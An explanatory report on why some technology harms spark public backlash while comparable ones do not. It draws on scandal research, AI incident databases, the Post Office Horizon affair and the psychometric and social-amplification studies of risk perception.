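# Why some technology harms cause a public backlash and comparable ones do not

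## What a public backlash is and why most harms never cause one

Some harms from technology lead to scandal, protest and new laws, while others of similar size go almost unnoticed. Germans put up with factory smoke in the years after the Second World War, but two decades later it had become a scandal, even though the air was much cleaner by then.

The German communication researcher Kepplinger (2018), in *Hidden Traps*, attributes the change to rising living standards. Poor people will accept risks to improve their lives, but people who are already comfortable gain too little from the same risks to tolerate them. So the postwar public accepted smoke and dirty rivers in exchange for a better life, and the press did not criticize the pollution. Once living standards had risen, newspapers presented it as a scandal, and environmental protection became a major political issue. The explanation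 is plausible, though living standards are only one of many things that change in a country over twenty years.

Some people who worry about artificial intelligence expect a "warning shot", a serious but survivable incident, to prompt action against greater dangers. They assume that the public reacts to harm roughly in proportion to its severity, but the history of scandal gives reasons to doubt this.

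Everyday speech blurs several terms that this report keeps separate. A **harm** is damage to people, property or rights, whether or not anyone hears of it. An **incident** is an event in which a technology caused harm or nearly did. A **scandal** is a real or alleged wrong that has become public, received heavy media coverage and met widespread disapproval. A **backlash** is a public reaction strong enough to produce protest, boycott, political demands or official action. **Salience** is how important people feel an issue is, as distinct from which policy they prefer. For example, a voter may always have favoured clean rivers but never considered them when voting.

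The drug thalidomide shows that harm, scandal and backlash can come years apart. The firm Grünenthal sold it in West Germany from 1957 as a sleeping pill called Contergan, without prescription, and kept doing so for years despite many reports of numbness and nerve damage. According to Mork's *Skandale der Bonner Republik*, a history of West German scandals, mothers gave birth to about 5,700 children with physical disabilities between 1958 and 1962, and some 3,000 of those children died within months. The paediatrician Widukind Lenz traced the malformations to the drug and told Grünenthal on November 15, 1961. Three days later the firm assured doctors and pharmacists that the drug's advantages outweighed its rare side effects. It withdrew the drug only after Lenz raised the alarm in a Sunday newspaper on November 26, and the scandal began then, years after the first harm. The backlash took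 longer still. The government rewrote its medicines law, but a full approval procedure for new drugs did not replace simple registration until 1978.

A scandal does not always lead to a backlash. After the Frankfurt prostitute Rosemarie Nitribitt was murdered in 1957, the press wrote for years about her wealth and her prominent clients. Novels, jokes and a successful film followed. Mork treats the affair as an outlet for moral indignation and names no resulting protest or law. By contrast, when the police occupied the offices of the magazine *Der Spiegel* in 1962 over an article on defence policy, demonstrators gathered in the big cities, students held sit-down strikes, and the defence minister had to resign.

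Harm and scandal can also occur without each other. Kepplinger's example of a grave wrong without a widespread scandal is US secretary of state Colin Powell's false assurance to the UN Security Council that Iraq had biological weapons. His example of a scandal over a wrong that never happened is from the town of Sebnitz in Saxony, where the media reported that neo-Nazis had murdered a young boy who had actually died of a heart defect.

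Sebnitz also matters for how to define a scandal. Mork defines one by a breach of norms, its disclosure and public outrage, which seems to require that the breach took place. Kepplinger (2025), in *Mechanizmy skandalizacji*, the Polish edition of a book on how scandals work, says there is a scandal when most of the interested public reacts with outrage and demands consequences, whether or not the wrong occurred. Kepplinger's definition is more workable, because under Mork's, Sebnitz would have stopped being a scandal on the day the cause of death came out, even though the outrage and its effects on the town were real.

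### How many wrongs become scandals

The most useful count comes from Kepplinger's research with Simone Ehmig. They asked 492 representatives of five competing unions and 122 journalists, spread over 22 German regions, about violations of values or norms. These informants knew of 2,015 violations for 1998. The media had reported more than 80 percent of them, including 90 percent of those in the church, the highest share, but only 38 percent of those in the media themselves. Only about 10 percent of the 2,015 became scandals. Taken at face value, these figures mean that roughly one in eight reported violations became a scandal (about 200 of over 1,600).

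Neither figure is exact, and both are probably too high for wrongs in general. The list omits wrongs that no outsider had heard of, so the share of all wrongs that end in scandal must be lower than a tenth. The 80 percent is inflated for a related reason: journalists and union officials presumably knew of many cases because they had written or read about them, so a list drawn from their knowledge will over-represent cases that newspapers covered.

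Kepplinger and Ehmig then chose 48 of the violations for closer study and collected the newspaper coverage of each.

| How the press treated the wrong, and what followed | Cases | Average number of reports | Share of reports denouncing the wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported, but not presented as a scandal | 11 | 10 | 1% |
| Presented as a scandal, without effect | 22 | 65 | 12% |
| Presented as a scandal, with effect | 15 | 86 | 16% |

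So most attempts to make a scandal failed. Even in those that succeeded, five in six reports contained no condemnation. The wrongs that the press left alone had far less coverage than the others, but successful attempts had only modestly more than failed ones, 86 reports against 65. Something besides the volume of coverage must have accounted for much of the difference between success and failure. Outrage may even have caused part of the gap in coverage, since an angry town gives its newspaper more to write about.

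The researchers classified cases as successes or failures based on telephone interviews with 224 people who had been directly involved. A case was a success if they described an outraged public, and a failure if they recalled no appreciable reaction from the general public to reports that condemned the wrong. This is a reasonable method for events that no pollster covered, but nobody asked the public itself, and participants have a stake in how the story went. An official who has been through weeks of hostile headlines may well remember them as public fury.

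The study has smaller problems too. The researchers picked the 48 cases deliberately, so 15 in 48 is not an estimate of how often such attempts succeed in general. The averages imply a total of about 2,830 reports, but Kepplinger gives 2,527, so the averages are best treated as rough. The study also covers local breaches of norms in Germany in 1998, before social media, and not harms from technology in particular. The broad result that most known wrongs never become scandals should still hold, because no plausible error would raise the share that do from a tenth to a half.

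Research on American presidential misconduct points the same way. In *Scandal and Silence*, Entman (2012) used case studies from 1988 to 2008 to argue that the media neglect most corruption and produce too little scandal coverage, contrary to the common belief that they chase every hint of it.

The count does not show that severity is irrelevant. Scholars of scandal disagree about this, and the University of Alberta's *Why some people are immune from scandal—until they’re not* (2020) calls the two sides "objectivists" and "constructivists". Objectivists expect social consequences to rise with the severity of the act. Constructivists hold that misconduct is neither necessary nor sufficient for a scandal, and that the media make the difference. Sebnitz shows that misconduct is not necessary. But a scandal rate of 10 percent would still fit the objectivist view if those cases were the worst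 10 percent. Deciding between the two views requires comparing wrongs of similar severity, which is harder than it sounds.

### Why comparable harms are hard to find

In Kepplinger's most closely matched examples, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983 and an American missile brought down an Iranian one in 1988. About 300 people died each time. *Time* and *Newsweek* illustrated the Soviet case with photomontages suggesting that the pilot was near enough to see what he was shooting at. They presented the Iranian case as a tragedy in which complex machinery had overwhelmed the American crew, and *Time* gave it only the edge of its cover. But the victims and culprits also differed, and the magazines were American. Someone who believes that the Soviet pilot knew better than the American crew what he was shooting at will say that the coverage followed the facts.

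A deadlier event can draw less scrutiny and blame than a smaller one. *Blunders, Scandals, and Strategic Communication in U.S. Foreign Policy* (Entman and Stonbely, 2018) compares two events that were not technology harms: the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people, and the 2012 attack on the US consulate in Benghazi, Libya, which killed four Americans. Documents showed that President George W. Bush had received a warning about Osama bin Laden's intentions weeks before September 11, while investigators found no comparable warning to top officials before Benghazi. Congress nonetheless held 32 hearings on Benghazi and 22 on September 11, and *USA Today* ran 115 items on who was to blame for Benghazi and 66 on who was to blame for September 11. Only one story in the September 11 sample, on NBC, blamed Bush alone.

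The totals are hard to compare because the September 11 sample starts eight months after the attack and covers about two and a half years, while the Benghazi sample starts the day after and covers three. *The New York Times* also published slightly more about September 11 than about Benghazi, and far more on its front page. The harder problem is that a catastrophe can rally a country around its leaders, so that the greater harm gets less blame *because* it is greater. Entman and Stonbely reply that President Obama could have rallied the country in a similar way around the four people killed in Benghazi, and that the parties' skill in presenting events mattered more than the facts. They may be right, but comparing two cases this different cannot separate the effect of the parties' skill from the effect of the scale of the harm.

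Comparing harms requires deciding what to measure. Two German presidents, Johannes Rau in 1999 and Christian Wulff in 2011, faced accusations of accepting favours. The accusations against Rau involved larger sums, and the money came from a bank owned by the state he had governed. Wulff had borrowed from a friend at an unusually low rate to buy a house, and rich friends were said to have paid for his holidays. Kepplinger expected Rau's to be the bigger scandal because more money was involved, but 14 percent of articles about Rau were negative, against 41 percent of those about Wulff. Rau stayed in office. Wulff resigned in 2012, and a court later acquitted him of all corruption charges. But Wulff had also left a threatening message on a newspaper editor's voicemail, and news of it revived the affair as it was fading. Whether the two cases are comparable depends on whether the message counts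 as part of the wrong.

Kepplinger calls what happened to Rau a "mediated conflict", in which two camps in the media offer rival accounts of what happened and who is responsible. In a scandal, the media quickly agree on the culprit, and the only open questions are how and when to punish. Many harms that the public seems not to have cared about may have ended in this kind of dispute.

Timing also matters. Journalists had known since 1953 about the Nazi career of Theodor Oberländer, the West German minister for expellees. It became a scandal only in 1959, after a trial of men involved in shooting Jews had drawn wide attention to unpunished crimes, and he resigned the next year. In Mork's account, public attitudes had changed much more than the known facts about him.

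### How to study the cases that failed

The literature review in *Scandals in the Modern Media Environment* (2020) includes a number of studies that each examine a single scandal. Such studies can reconstruct how an affair unfolded, but they cannot show which of its features caused the scandal, because affairs that nobody remembers may have had the same features. In Kepplinger and Ehmig's 48 cases, the press condemned the wrongdoing in 37, but the public was outraged in only 15 of those. Anyone who looked only at those 15 might conclude that press condemnation produces outrage.

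Three kinds of study get round the problem, each at a price.

- **The same practice exposed twice.** Here the harm stays roughly constant while the moment, the messenger and the evidence change. Oberländer's past is one example; the US National Security Agency's collection of phone records and the harvesting of Facebook users' data for political campaigns are two more. But a second exposure usually brings fresh material, as East German accusations of war crimes did in 1959. There is a subtler bias too: people notice such pairs because the second attempt succeeded, so practices exposed twice to no effect rarely make the list.
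- **Experiments that change one feature.** Researchers give randomly chosen groups the same story with a single detail altered, such as whether a person or an algorithm made a harmful decision. Any difference in anger must then come from that detail. What they measure is a reaction on a questionnaire minutes after reading, which is a long way from a boycott.
- **Samples that include non-events.** Kepplinger and Ehmig's count is one. It depends on somebody drawing up the list of wrongs without relying on the news, and as their informants show, that is difficult to do.

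Most of the wrongs on Kepplinger and Ehmig's list had already been in the news, so publicity can be only one of several steps toward a backlash. Somebody first has to notice the damage and trace it to a technology, as Lenz did with thalidomide. People have to find the danger alarming. They have to hold someone responsible, which is harder when a machine made the decision, and they may judge a government and a company differently. They have to care enough to act, and people often do little to protect things they say they value. Editors have to give the story space despite competing news. Finally, politicians, campaigners or officials have to turn the anger into a specific demand.

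## How a harm is noticed and traced to a technology

People harmed by a technology often have difficulty tracing the damage to its cause, and they do not always have a doctor like Lenz to do it for them.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path from harm to public record as a series of filters. The paper is about AI, but the first four filters apply to any technology. First, the damage has to take a form that someone can notice (detection). Second, someone has to recognize that the technology caused it (attribution). Third, someone has to make a record, and the record has to survive. Fourth, the record has to reach a person who will report it (disclosure). The remaining two filters are whether a database picks up the report and whether the report fits the database's definitions. A harm can stop at any point.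 If a hospital's software recommends the wrong dose and the patient gets worse, the doctor may blame the disease. If the doctor suspects the software, the hospital may still settle the matter privately.

Mengesha and colleagues compare how likely different harms are to be noticed. A shocking reply from a chatbot in the United States has a good chance, because it spreads on social media and the company has to issue a statement. So does a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. Cases of algorithmic bias that reach the courts fall in between. The least likely to be noticed is the harm from a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that marks down people from certain postcodes. No borrower can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

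Nearly all the listed biases make harm from the credit model less likely to be noticed. The model works out of sight (visibility), its effect is hard to detect in any one decision (detection), and the lender gains nothing by publishing it (disclosure incentive). The harm makes a dull news story (media salience), it happens in a language that gets less coverage (geography and language), and the victims have no public platform (victim voice).

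These biases multiply. Suppose, using invented rates, that a conspicuous harm has an 80 percent chance of passing each of the four filters and an obscure harm has a 30 percent chance. The conspicuous harm then has a 41 percent chance of passing all four (0.8⁴), and the obscure harm has a 0.8 percent chance (0.3⁴). The conspicuous harm is less than three times as likely to pass any single filter but about 50 times as likely to pass all four.

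The calculation assumes that the filters are independent, so that getting through one doesn't change a harm's chances at the next. Real filters are probably correlated, since an articulate victim with a lawyer helps at every stage. If the two harms above are equally common, their average pass rate is 0.55. Multiplying that average across four filters predicts that 9 percent of harms get through, but 21 percent do, and about 98 in every 100 of those are the conspicuous kind. If passing one filter guaranteed passing the rest, a pass rate of 0.3 would let through 30 percent. Correlation can also be negative, in which case fewer harms get through than the multiplication predicts. For example, a large organization keeps thorough records but also employs lawyers to keep them private, so the harms it documents best may be the ones it is least likely to disclose.

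### Slow, scattered and statistical harms

Some harms go unnoticed because no single victim can tell that anything unusual has happened. Suppose a product raises the number of heart attacks by 5 percent in a town that normally has 100 a year. Chance alone makes the yearly number vary by about ten in either direction, so the five extra cases would not stand out, and no patient could know whether they were one of the five. Across a thousand such towns, there would be 5,000 extra cases against a chance variation of roughly 300, and the effect would be obvious, but only if somebody had a reason to pool the records and did so.

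Slow harms pose a different problem because they have no clear moment to report. The two databases behind *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) define an incident as a single event, and one requires it to be sudden, so a gradual loss of creative skill would not qualify, however large. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, names emotional dependence and subtle persuasion as harms that rarely produce a reportable event. The study contains no child's own account because every case came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. Nobody has counted the missing cases, but underreporting is a strong inference because these collection methods would miss such harms even if they were common.

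### Why users of a personalized system cannot compare

Everyone who buys a printed newspaper sees the same advertisements, so a financial adviser can spot one for a fraudulent tax scheme and complain on behalf of readers who might fall for it. Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues, in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, point out that complaints about advertising have mostly come from such third parties and seldom the most vulnerable people. Online, a platform can show the advertisement only to people in financial trouble, so the adviser never sees it. Milano and colleagues call this loss of shared context "epistemic fragmentation".

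Exclusion is even harder to notice. If a platform never shows a woman advertisements for well-paid jobs, she sees nothing to complain about. Telling users why they see a particular advertisement would not help her, because she would need to know what the platform shows other people.

A test of the American grocery service Instacart shows how much coordination it can take to discover that shoppers are being shown different prices for the same item. In September 2025, researchers asked volunteers to put the same 18 to 20 items from the same store into their online baskets at the same time and send in screenshots. Of 437 participants, 193 supplied usable data. According to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), 74 percent of the items had more than one price, and a dozen eggs at one Washington store had five, from $3.99 to $4.79. Instacart told retailers in its marketing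 that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment".

Instacart had been running the price tests since 2023 (Associated Press, 2025, *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay*), and it stopped them in the same month that the study came out. The company said that it had assigned prices at random, without using personal data, and the volunteers' prices did not differ meaningfully by age, race, gender or income. The damage may therefore have been modest. Groundwork Collaborative's figure of $1,200 a year for a family of four assumes that a household always gets the higher price. But the price differences stayed hidden for about two years because each shopper could see only their own prices.

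### What incident databases contain

Much of what researchers know about AI harms comes from two public collections. Volunteers send reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and editors sort them. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news coverage automatically. By Mengesha and colleagues' count, the database held 1,460 incidents in 2026 and the monitor held 9,218. Because both rely mainly on news coverage, most of the harms they contain had already passed the four filters and reached a newsroom.

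The contents of incident databases depend heavily on who collects them. Just 123 named contributors had supplied 84 percent of the submissions to the AI Incident Database. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that the number of articles attached to an incident often depends on one prolific submitter, so it may not reflect public interest. One submitter described stopping the search when new articles added nothing interesting or when time ran out. The OECD monitor, by contrast, can enter one event several times if coverage continues, because its software groups articles within a four-day window.

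Well-known companies appear most often in AI incident data. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), Tesla has the most entries as an operator of AI systems, with 39, followed by Facebook with 36 and Google with 28. These counts must partly reflect how many people use the companies' products and how readily journalists write about them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which uses 1,901 incidents, acknowledges that media-based databases overrepresent large English-speaking companies.

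The bias also changes over time, which makes trends hard to interpret. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public excitement about AI raises the number of reports, while growing familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy.

The number of recorded incidents can be a poor guide to the scale of a harm, as it is with chatbots and suicide. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in 2025 American users had about 4 million conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for that year, six of which described individual cases. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and a bad reply is a much smaller harm than a death. The trend is better evidence of the mismatch. Matching entries rose from two to 12 between 2024 and 2025, while the estimated number of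 bad conversations rose by a factor of 1.7. Conversations about suicide tripled over the same period, so a smaller share of them went badly, even though the database seemed to show chatbots getting much worse.

Some researchers use the responses recorded in these databases to study which AI incidents anger the public. The databases include only harms that someone noticed, so they can give a minimum for the number of harms of a given kind but cannot show what the unnoticed ones had in common.

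### The Post Office Horizon case

Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, did enormous damage that its victims noticed almost at once, but the national outcry came more than twenty years later.

The state-owned Post Office began installing the Horizon accounting system in its branches in about September 1999. Some staff at Fujitsu, the supplier, already knew that bugs could make the accounts show losses that had never happened, according to the official Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). Most branches belonged to postmasters, who ran them under contract and had to make good any shortfall. When they could not explain one, the Post Office often treated them as thieves. Between 2000 and autumn 2013 it brought its own prosecutions in England and Wales based on Horizon data, and prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland brought similar cases.

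The inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people. Thousands more lost their contracts or paid money they had never owed. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation by mid-2025. Families attribute 13 suicides to the affair. The inquiry's chair could not determine the cause of those deaths but said a connection was a real possibility.

Postmasters began complaining about the Post Office's Horizon IT system almost as soon as it arrived, so people noticed the harm early. Those complaints did not establish that the system was at fault, because each postmaster saw only one set of accounts and the Post Office told those who complained that nobody else had the problem (Tobitt, 2024, *Attention to Post Office Horizon IT scandal*). Personalized systems isolate their users by design, but here the Post Office isolated them by giving false answers when they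 rang for help.

Thomson's *Bankruptcy, prosecution and disrupted livelihoods*, the first press investigation of the Post Office's Horizon accounting system, shows how hard it was for postmasters to trace their losses to the software. Jo Hamilton, a postmistress in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting and assumed that the losses were her own fault until other postmasters contacted her after her case. Lee Castleton blamed the computer and fought the Post Office in court over £27,000, but he could not afford an expert to examine the system logs. The judge decided that Horizon was working properly, and Castleton went bankrupt owing £321,000.

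An accountant who reported on another postmaster's case reasoned that a flawed system would have caused trouble at all 14,000 branches "and not only a handful", though he said he would still want to inspect the terminal. But an intermittent bug need not affect every branch, and he had no way of knowing how many had complained. A Post Office manager told a postmistress that the civil and criminal courts had exonerated the system. Those courts had relied on Horizon's figures, and their convictions helped to secure later ones.

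The fault in the Post Office's Horizon accounting software took years to become public. Alan Bates, a subpostmaster in north Wales, approached the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* in 2004, but its reporter could do little with one source. Lee Castleton, another subpostmaster, became the second source in 2008. The magazine published Rebecca Thomson's article on seven cases in May 2009. The Post Office denied that the software was faulty and said it had received no complaints. Hardly anyone except BBC journalists in Wales followed up the story.

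That year Bates and others founded the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. Members of Parliament took up the cause, the BBC's *Panorama* broadcast a film in 2015, and about 555 postmasters sued the Post Office together. On 16 December 2019 the High Court ruled in *Bates & others -v- Post Office* (2019) that Horizon had contained bugs, errors and defects. The judge called the Post Office's position "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat" (quoted in Marshall's *Denialism*, 2020).

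The case does not follow the funnel's order exactly, because disclosure came ten years before a court settled the attribution and helped bring about that ruling. Tobitt tells of a customer who put a copy of *Computer Weekly* on a postmaster's counter and told him he was not the only one having problems. A single report can make every similar harm more likely to pass the earlier filters.

### What the television drama added

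The facts were public well before January 2024. The Court of Appeal had quashed 39 convictions on one day in April 2021, and the total number quashed had reached 93. A public inquiry had been hearing from victims since February 2022. *Panorama* had made three films, the journalist Nick Wallis had published a book, and *Computer Weekly* had run about 350 articles.

Few people had paid attention to the Post Office Horizon affair. *Media Coverage of the Post Office Trial* (2026), a confidential note released by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, records only 16 pieces in the opening week of the 2018 trial, the busiest week. Gerard went through fifteen years of newspaper archives for *Liz Gerard's Notebook*, a column on the press, and found that the national papers had put the affair at the top of the front page twice. The *Sun*'s earlier stories would together have filled just under five pages.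 When the Post Office agreed to pay £58 million to end the lawsuit, the *Sun* reported it at the foot of the City page and *The Times* on page 31, as a story about the cost to the business.

ITV began broadcasting *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* on 1 January 2024. Its four episodes averaged just under 10 million viewers, and within weeks Gerard counted 39 front-page leads. A petition to strip the former chief executive Paula Vennells of an honour, which had stood at about 4,000 signatures for much of three years, passed a million. In January the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised a law to quash some 700 convictions. Parliament took the unusual step of overturning court verdicts when it passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act in May.

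The drama revealed little, but it brought the case a wider audience. Wallis, who worked on it as a consultant, thinks it also increased sympathy for individual postmasters, whom news reports of court rulings had left faceless. Some of what followed was already under way. The Post Office Project's *Can ITV make the Post Office a story for 2024?* (2024) noted that coverage had been rising at the end of 2023, and ministers had already offered £600,000 to each person whose conviction a court overturned. A general election was also due, which gave politicians a reason to hurry.

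Polling gives some idea of the drama's effect. YouGov's score for the Post Office's brand fell from 38.0 in September 2020 to 22.9 on the eve of the broadcast, according to City AM's *The Post Office is struggling to recover*. By 15 January it had dropped to 8.4, according to YouGov's *Mr Bates has taken the Post Office's brand to historic lows* (2024). The score therefore fell about as much in two weeks as it had in the previous three years. The real drop was probably steeper, because YouGov averages its scores over four weeks, and half of that period came before the first episode.

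The drama could not have caused this outcry in 2009. Its producers could present the postmasters as innocent because a judge had already found against the software. In 2009 they would have had only seven people's accounts, which the Post Office flatly denied, and even in 2015 the Post Office threatened to sue *Panorama*. More than two years after the outcry, *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes compensation as still slow and adversarial.

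### Who carries a harm past the filters

A group of 555 postmasters won in 2019, twelve years after Castleton lost on his own. Joint litigation spreads the cost and puts the cases side by side, which makes it harder to blame each loss on a careless postmaster. Establishing a fact this way is still expensive. Hyde reports that legal fees and repayments to the investors who funded the lawsuit took much of the settlement.

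Whistleblowers can help the public both notice a harm and trace it to its source, because they know the cause and may hold the records. Edward Snowden did this with documents on American surveillance. If a Fujitsu engineer had publicly described Horizon's faults in 1999, the postmasters might not have had to make most of their argument. But a warning helps only if it reaches someone willing to act on it. A campaigner named McCormack wrote to Vennells dozens of times about the postmasters' troubles and told Computer Weekly that he was labelled an "agitator" for it.

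Specialist reporters are often the ones who listen. Writers at a magazine for IT professionals already knew that software can fail, and they could keep returning to a story that bored general editors. In 2018 Wallis raised more than £9,000 from the public to attend the whole trial, because no news desk was likely to pay for a reporter to be there every day. As an example of what happens without such reporters, Gerard notes that no national newspaper had anyone at the inquiry in December 2023 when former investigators gave evidence about bonuses for successful prosecutions. A month later, after the drama, the *Telegraph* led its front page with the bonuses.

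Finally, researchers can gather complaints that are weak evidence on their own. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes how Ian Russell spent years seeking data from technology companies about the last months of his 14-year-old daughter Molly. It supports a proposal by the researchers Nathan Matias and Amy Orben for a public register of possible digital harms. People would submit their experiences before anyone had proved the harm, and scientists would use the register to choose what to investigate first. This would increase the risk of false alarms like the one in Sebnitz, so the register would need a quick way to remove entries that turn out to be wrong.

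## Which risks people find alarming

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 probably killed nobody, yet it devastated the company that owned the plant and brought stricter rules for the whole industry. In the same period, Americans took little interest in radon gas in their homes or in driving without a seat belt, though each killed thousands of them a year. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, used these cases to ask why the size of a danger predicts public alarm so poorly. Experts had thoroughly documented the dangers of radon and of driving without a seat belt, so a failure to notice the harm does not explain the difference. Fear also differs from anger at a wrongdoer, which depends on whom people hold responsible.

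### Voluntary and involuntary risks

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out from statistics how much danger Americans would accept. For each activity he compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit in dollars, measured by what people spent on the activity or what it added to their income. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, as from those they did not choose, such as electric power generation.

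To arrive at his figure, Starr assumed that a society finds a risk acceptable if it has lived with it for years. But the Germans who put up with factory smoke after the war may have had no better option.

Fischhoff, Slovic and three colleagues asked people directly. In their 1978 study, *How safe is safe enough?*, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought most of the current risks were too high, which counts against Starr's assumption. Their ratings of existing risk also had little to do with their ratings of benefit. A relationship appeared only when the researchers adjusted each risk to the level the participants would accept, which showed that people were willing to accept more risk in return for more benefit, as Starr had supposed.

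### Dread and unknown risk

The same study began what psychologists call the psychometric approach to risk. Besides judging how risky each activity was, participants rated it on nine seven-point scales. These covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it is new, whether the people exposed understand it, whether scientists do, whether it kills at once or later, whether it kills one person at a time or many together, whether people have learned to live with it or dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

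The researchers then averaged the ratings, which gave one number for each activity on each scale, or 270 numbers in all. Many of the scales moved together. For example, an activity that people rated as uncontrollable usually also scored high for catastrophe. Factor analysis exploits this overlap by looking for a few underlying scores that can reproduce most of the ratings. With two factors, the average rating of hazard *i* on scale *j* is approximately

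rating = a_j × D_i + b_j × U_i

where D and U are the hazard's scores on the two factors, and a and b (the "loadings") express how strongly each scale reflects each factor. The 270 averages shrink to 60 scores and 18 loadings.

Later studies used more hazards and rating scales, and the names of the factors became standard. **Dread risk** combines a lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, and a feeling of dread. **Unknown risk** combines novelty, delayed effects, and ignorance among both scientists and the people exposed. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) plotted 81 hazards on these two axes.

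| | Lower dread | Higher dread |
|---|---|---|
| **More unknown** | Microwave ovens, water fluoridation, saccharin | Nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste, genetic engineering |
| **Less unknown** | Bicycles, power mowers, home swimming pools | Handguns, coal-mining accidents, dynamite |

The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strongly they wanted strict regulation to reduce it. A hazard's score on unknown risk was a much weaker guide to these views.

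In an early comparison by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while a group of risk specialists ranked it 20th and motor vehicles first. The specialists' rankings closely followed the number of deaths a year. The League members also had a fair idea of those numbers. They estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths of any item in an ordinary year, but they expected a very large number in a disastrous one. So their fear did not come from a mistaken belief that nuclear power was already killing many people.

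The two-factor pattern does not hold for every risk. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) reran the analysis and found that catastrophe, fatality and dread consistently grouped together, as did ignorance among the public and ignorance among scientists. But for half of the risks studied, control and voluntary exposure formed a third factor. This gives some support to Starr's view that choice matters in its own right. It also means that studies that treat voluntariness as part of dread may hide the effect of voluntariness.

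### Why a small accident can matter greatly

A train crash can kill many people and cause little stir beyond their families and friends, while a minor mishap at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause widespread concern. Slovic explains this by the **signal value** of accidents, meaning that people respond partly to what an event suggests about the future. People understand roughly how trains crash and how often, but a mishap in an unfamiliar system may mean that its operators do not understand it and that something worse is coming.

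An example with made-up numbers shows why this can be a reasonable inference. Suppose people think there is a 10 percent chance that a new type of reactor is badly designed and will have a serious accident once every 100 years on average, and a 90 percent chance that it is sound and will have one every 10,000 years. If a reactor of this type has a serious accident in its first year, the chance that the design is bad rises from 10 percent to about 92 percent, and the expected number of future accidents rises more than eightfold. One more train crash, added to a century of records, would barely change anyone's estimate of how often trains crash, so the reactor accident can justify more alarm than the train crash even if it hurt nobody.

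Kasperson and colleagues list sources of such signals besides accidents. A regulator's resignation on grounds of conscience suggests that the managers are hiding something. Official reassurance can also be a signal. When regulators tell people that a contaminant in their water poses a very low risk compared with other risks, people may conclude that the managers do not care about them.

An accident can also change how people perceive a hazard. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) compared surveys taken just before and just after the Soviet reactor disaster of 1986. Dread of nuclear power rose, but people also rated the risk as better known than before and its consequences as less severe, perhaps because most of the people near the plant had survived. The sample was small, and the study measured only the short-term effect.

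### One accident traced through its stages

Kasperson and colleagues developed the **social amplification of risk** framework to connect the psychology of individuals with what institutions and the press do. In this framework, information about a danger reaches the public through a series of "stations": scientists, government agencies, news media, campaigners, and finally friends and neighbours. Each station passes on some of what it receives, drops the rest and adds its own interpretation, so the signal may grow stronger or weaker, and "amplification" refers to both.

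Three Mile Island passed through the stages roughly as follows.

1. **The event.** The reactor released some radioactivity, and the direct harm to health was probably close to nothing.
2. **The flow of information.** News coverage was heavy. During the accident, reports spread that a bubble of hydrogen inside the reactor might explode within two days and blow off its top. Experts who disagree in public tend to deepen fear at this stage, because people conclude that nobody understands the danger. Kasperson and colleagues also doubt that balanced coverage helps much, since reassuring claims may not cancel out frightening ones.
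3. **Interpretation.** People fitted the news into what they already believed. For many of them nuclear energy evoked mushroom clouds, and the accident suggested that the industry could not control its own plants. Political groups took up the issue, and neighbours checked their reactions against each other's.
4. **Secondary effects.** Public opposition grew, regulators tightened the rules, and reactors around the world ran less.
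5. **Ripples.** The accident may have increased concern about other complex technologies, such as chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering.

The last two stages are the hardest to attribute to the accident. American utilities had nearly stopped ordering new reactors before 1979, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The accident added to the industry's troubles, but Kasperson and colleagues attribute more of them to it than the timing supports.

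Their clearest example of a ripple is a cheese recall. Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or because of bacterial contamination. French producers were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than a quarter, regardless of who had made it.

Experts can filter out risks before politicians and journalists hear about them. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a pesticide that was also present in leaded petrol. The agency knew that petrol fumes exposed many people to the chemical, but it concentrated on food and water because the public was worried about those. Politicians and journalists therefore heard about the cancer risks from grain and groundwater but not from petrol fumes.

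Critics object that no evidence could count against the social amplification of risk framework. A strong public reaction to a small risk counts as amplification and indifference to a large one counts as attenuation, and either can always be attributed to some person or institution that passed on information about the risk. Measurement is also a problem, because calling a reaction amplified requires knowing how large it should have been. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk apart from the social process, yet they pick their examples by comparing public concern with expert estimates.

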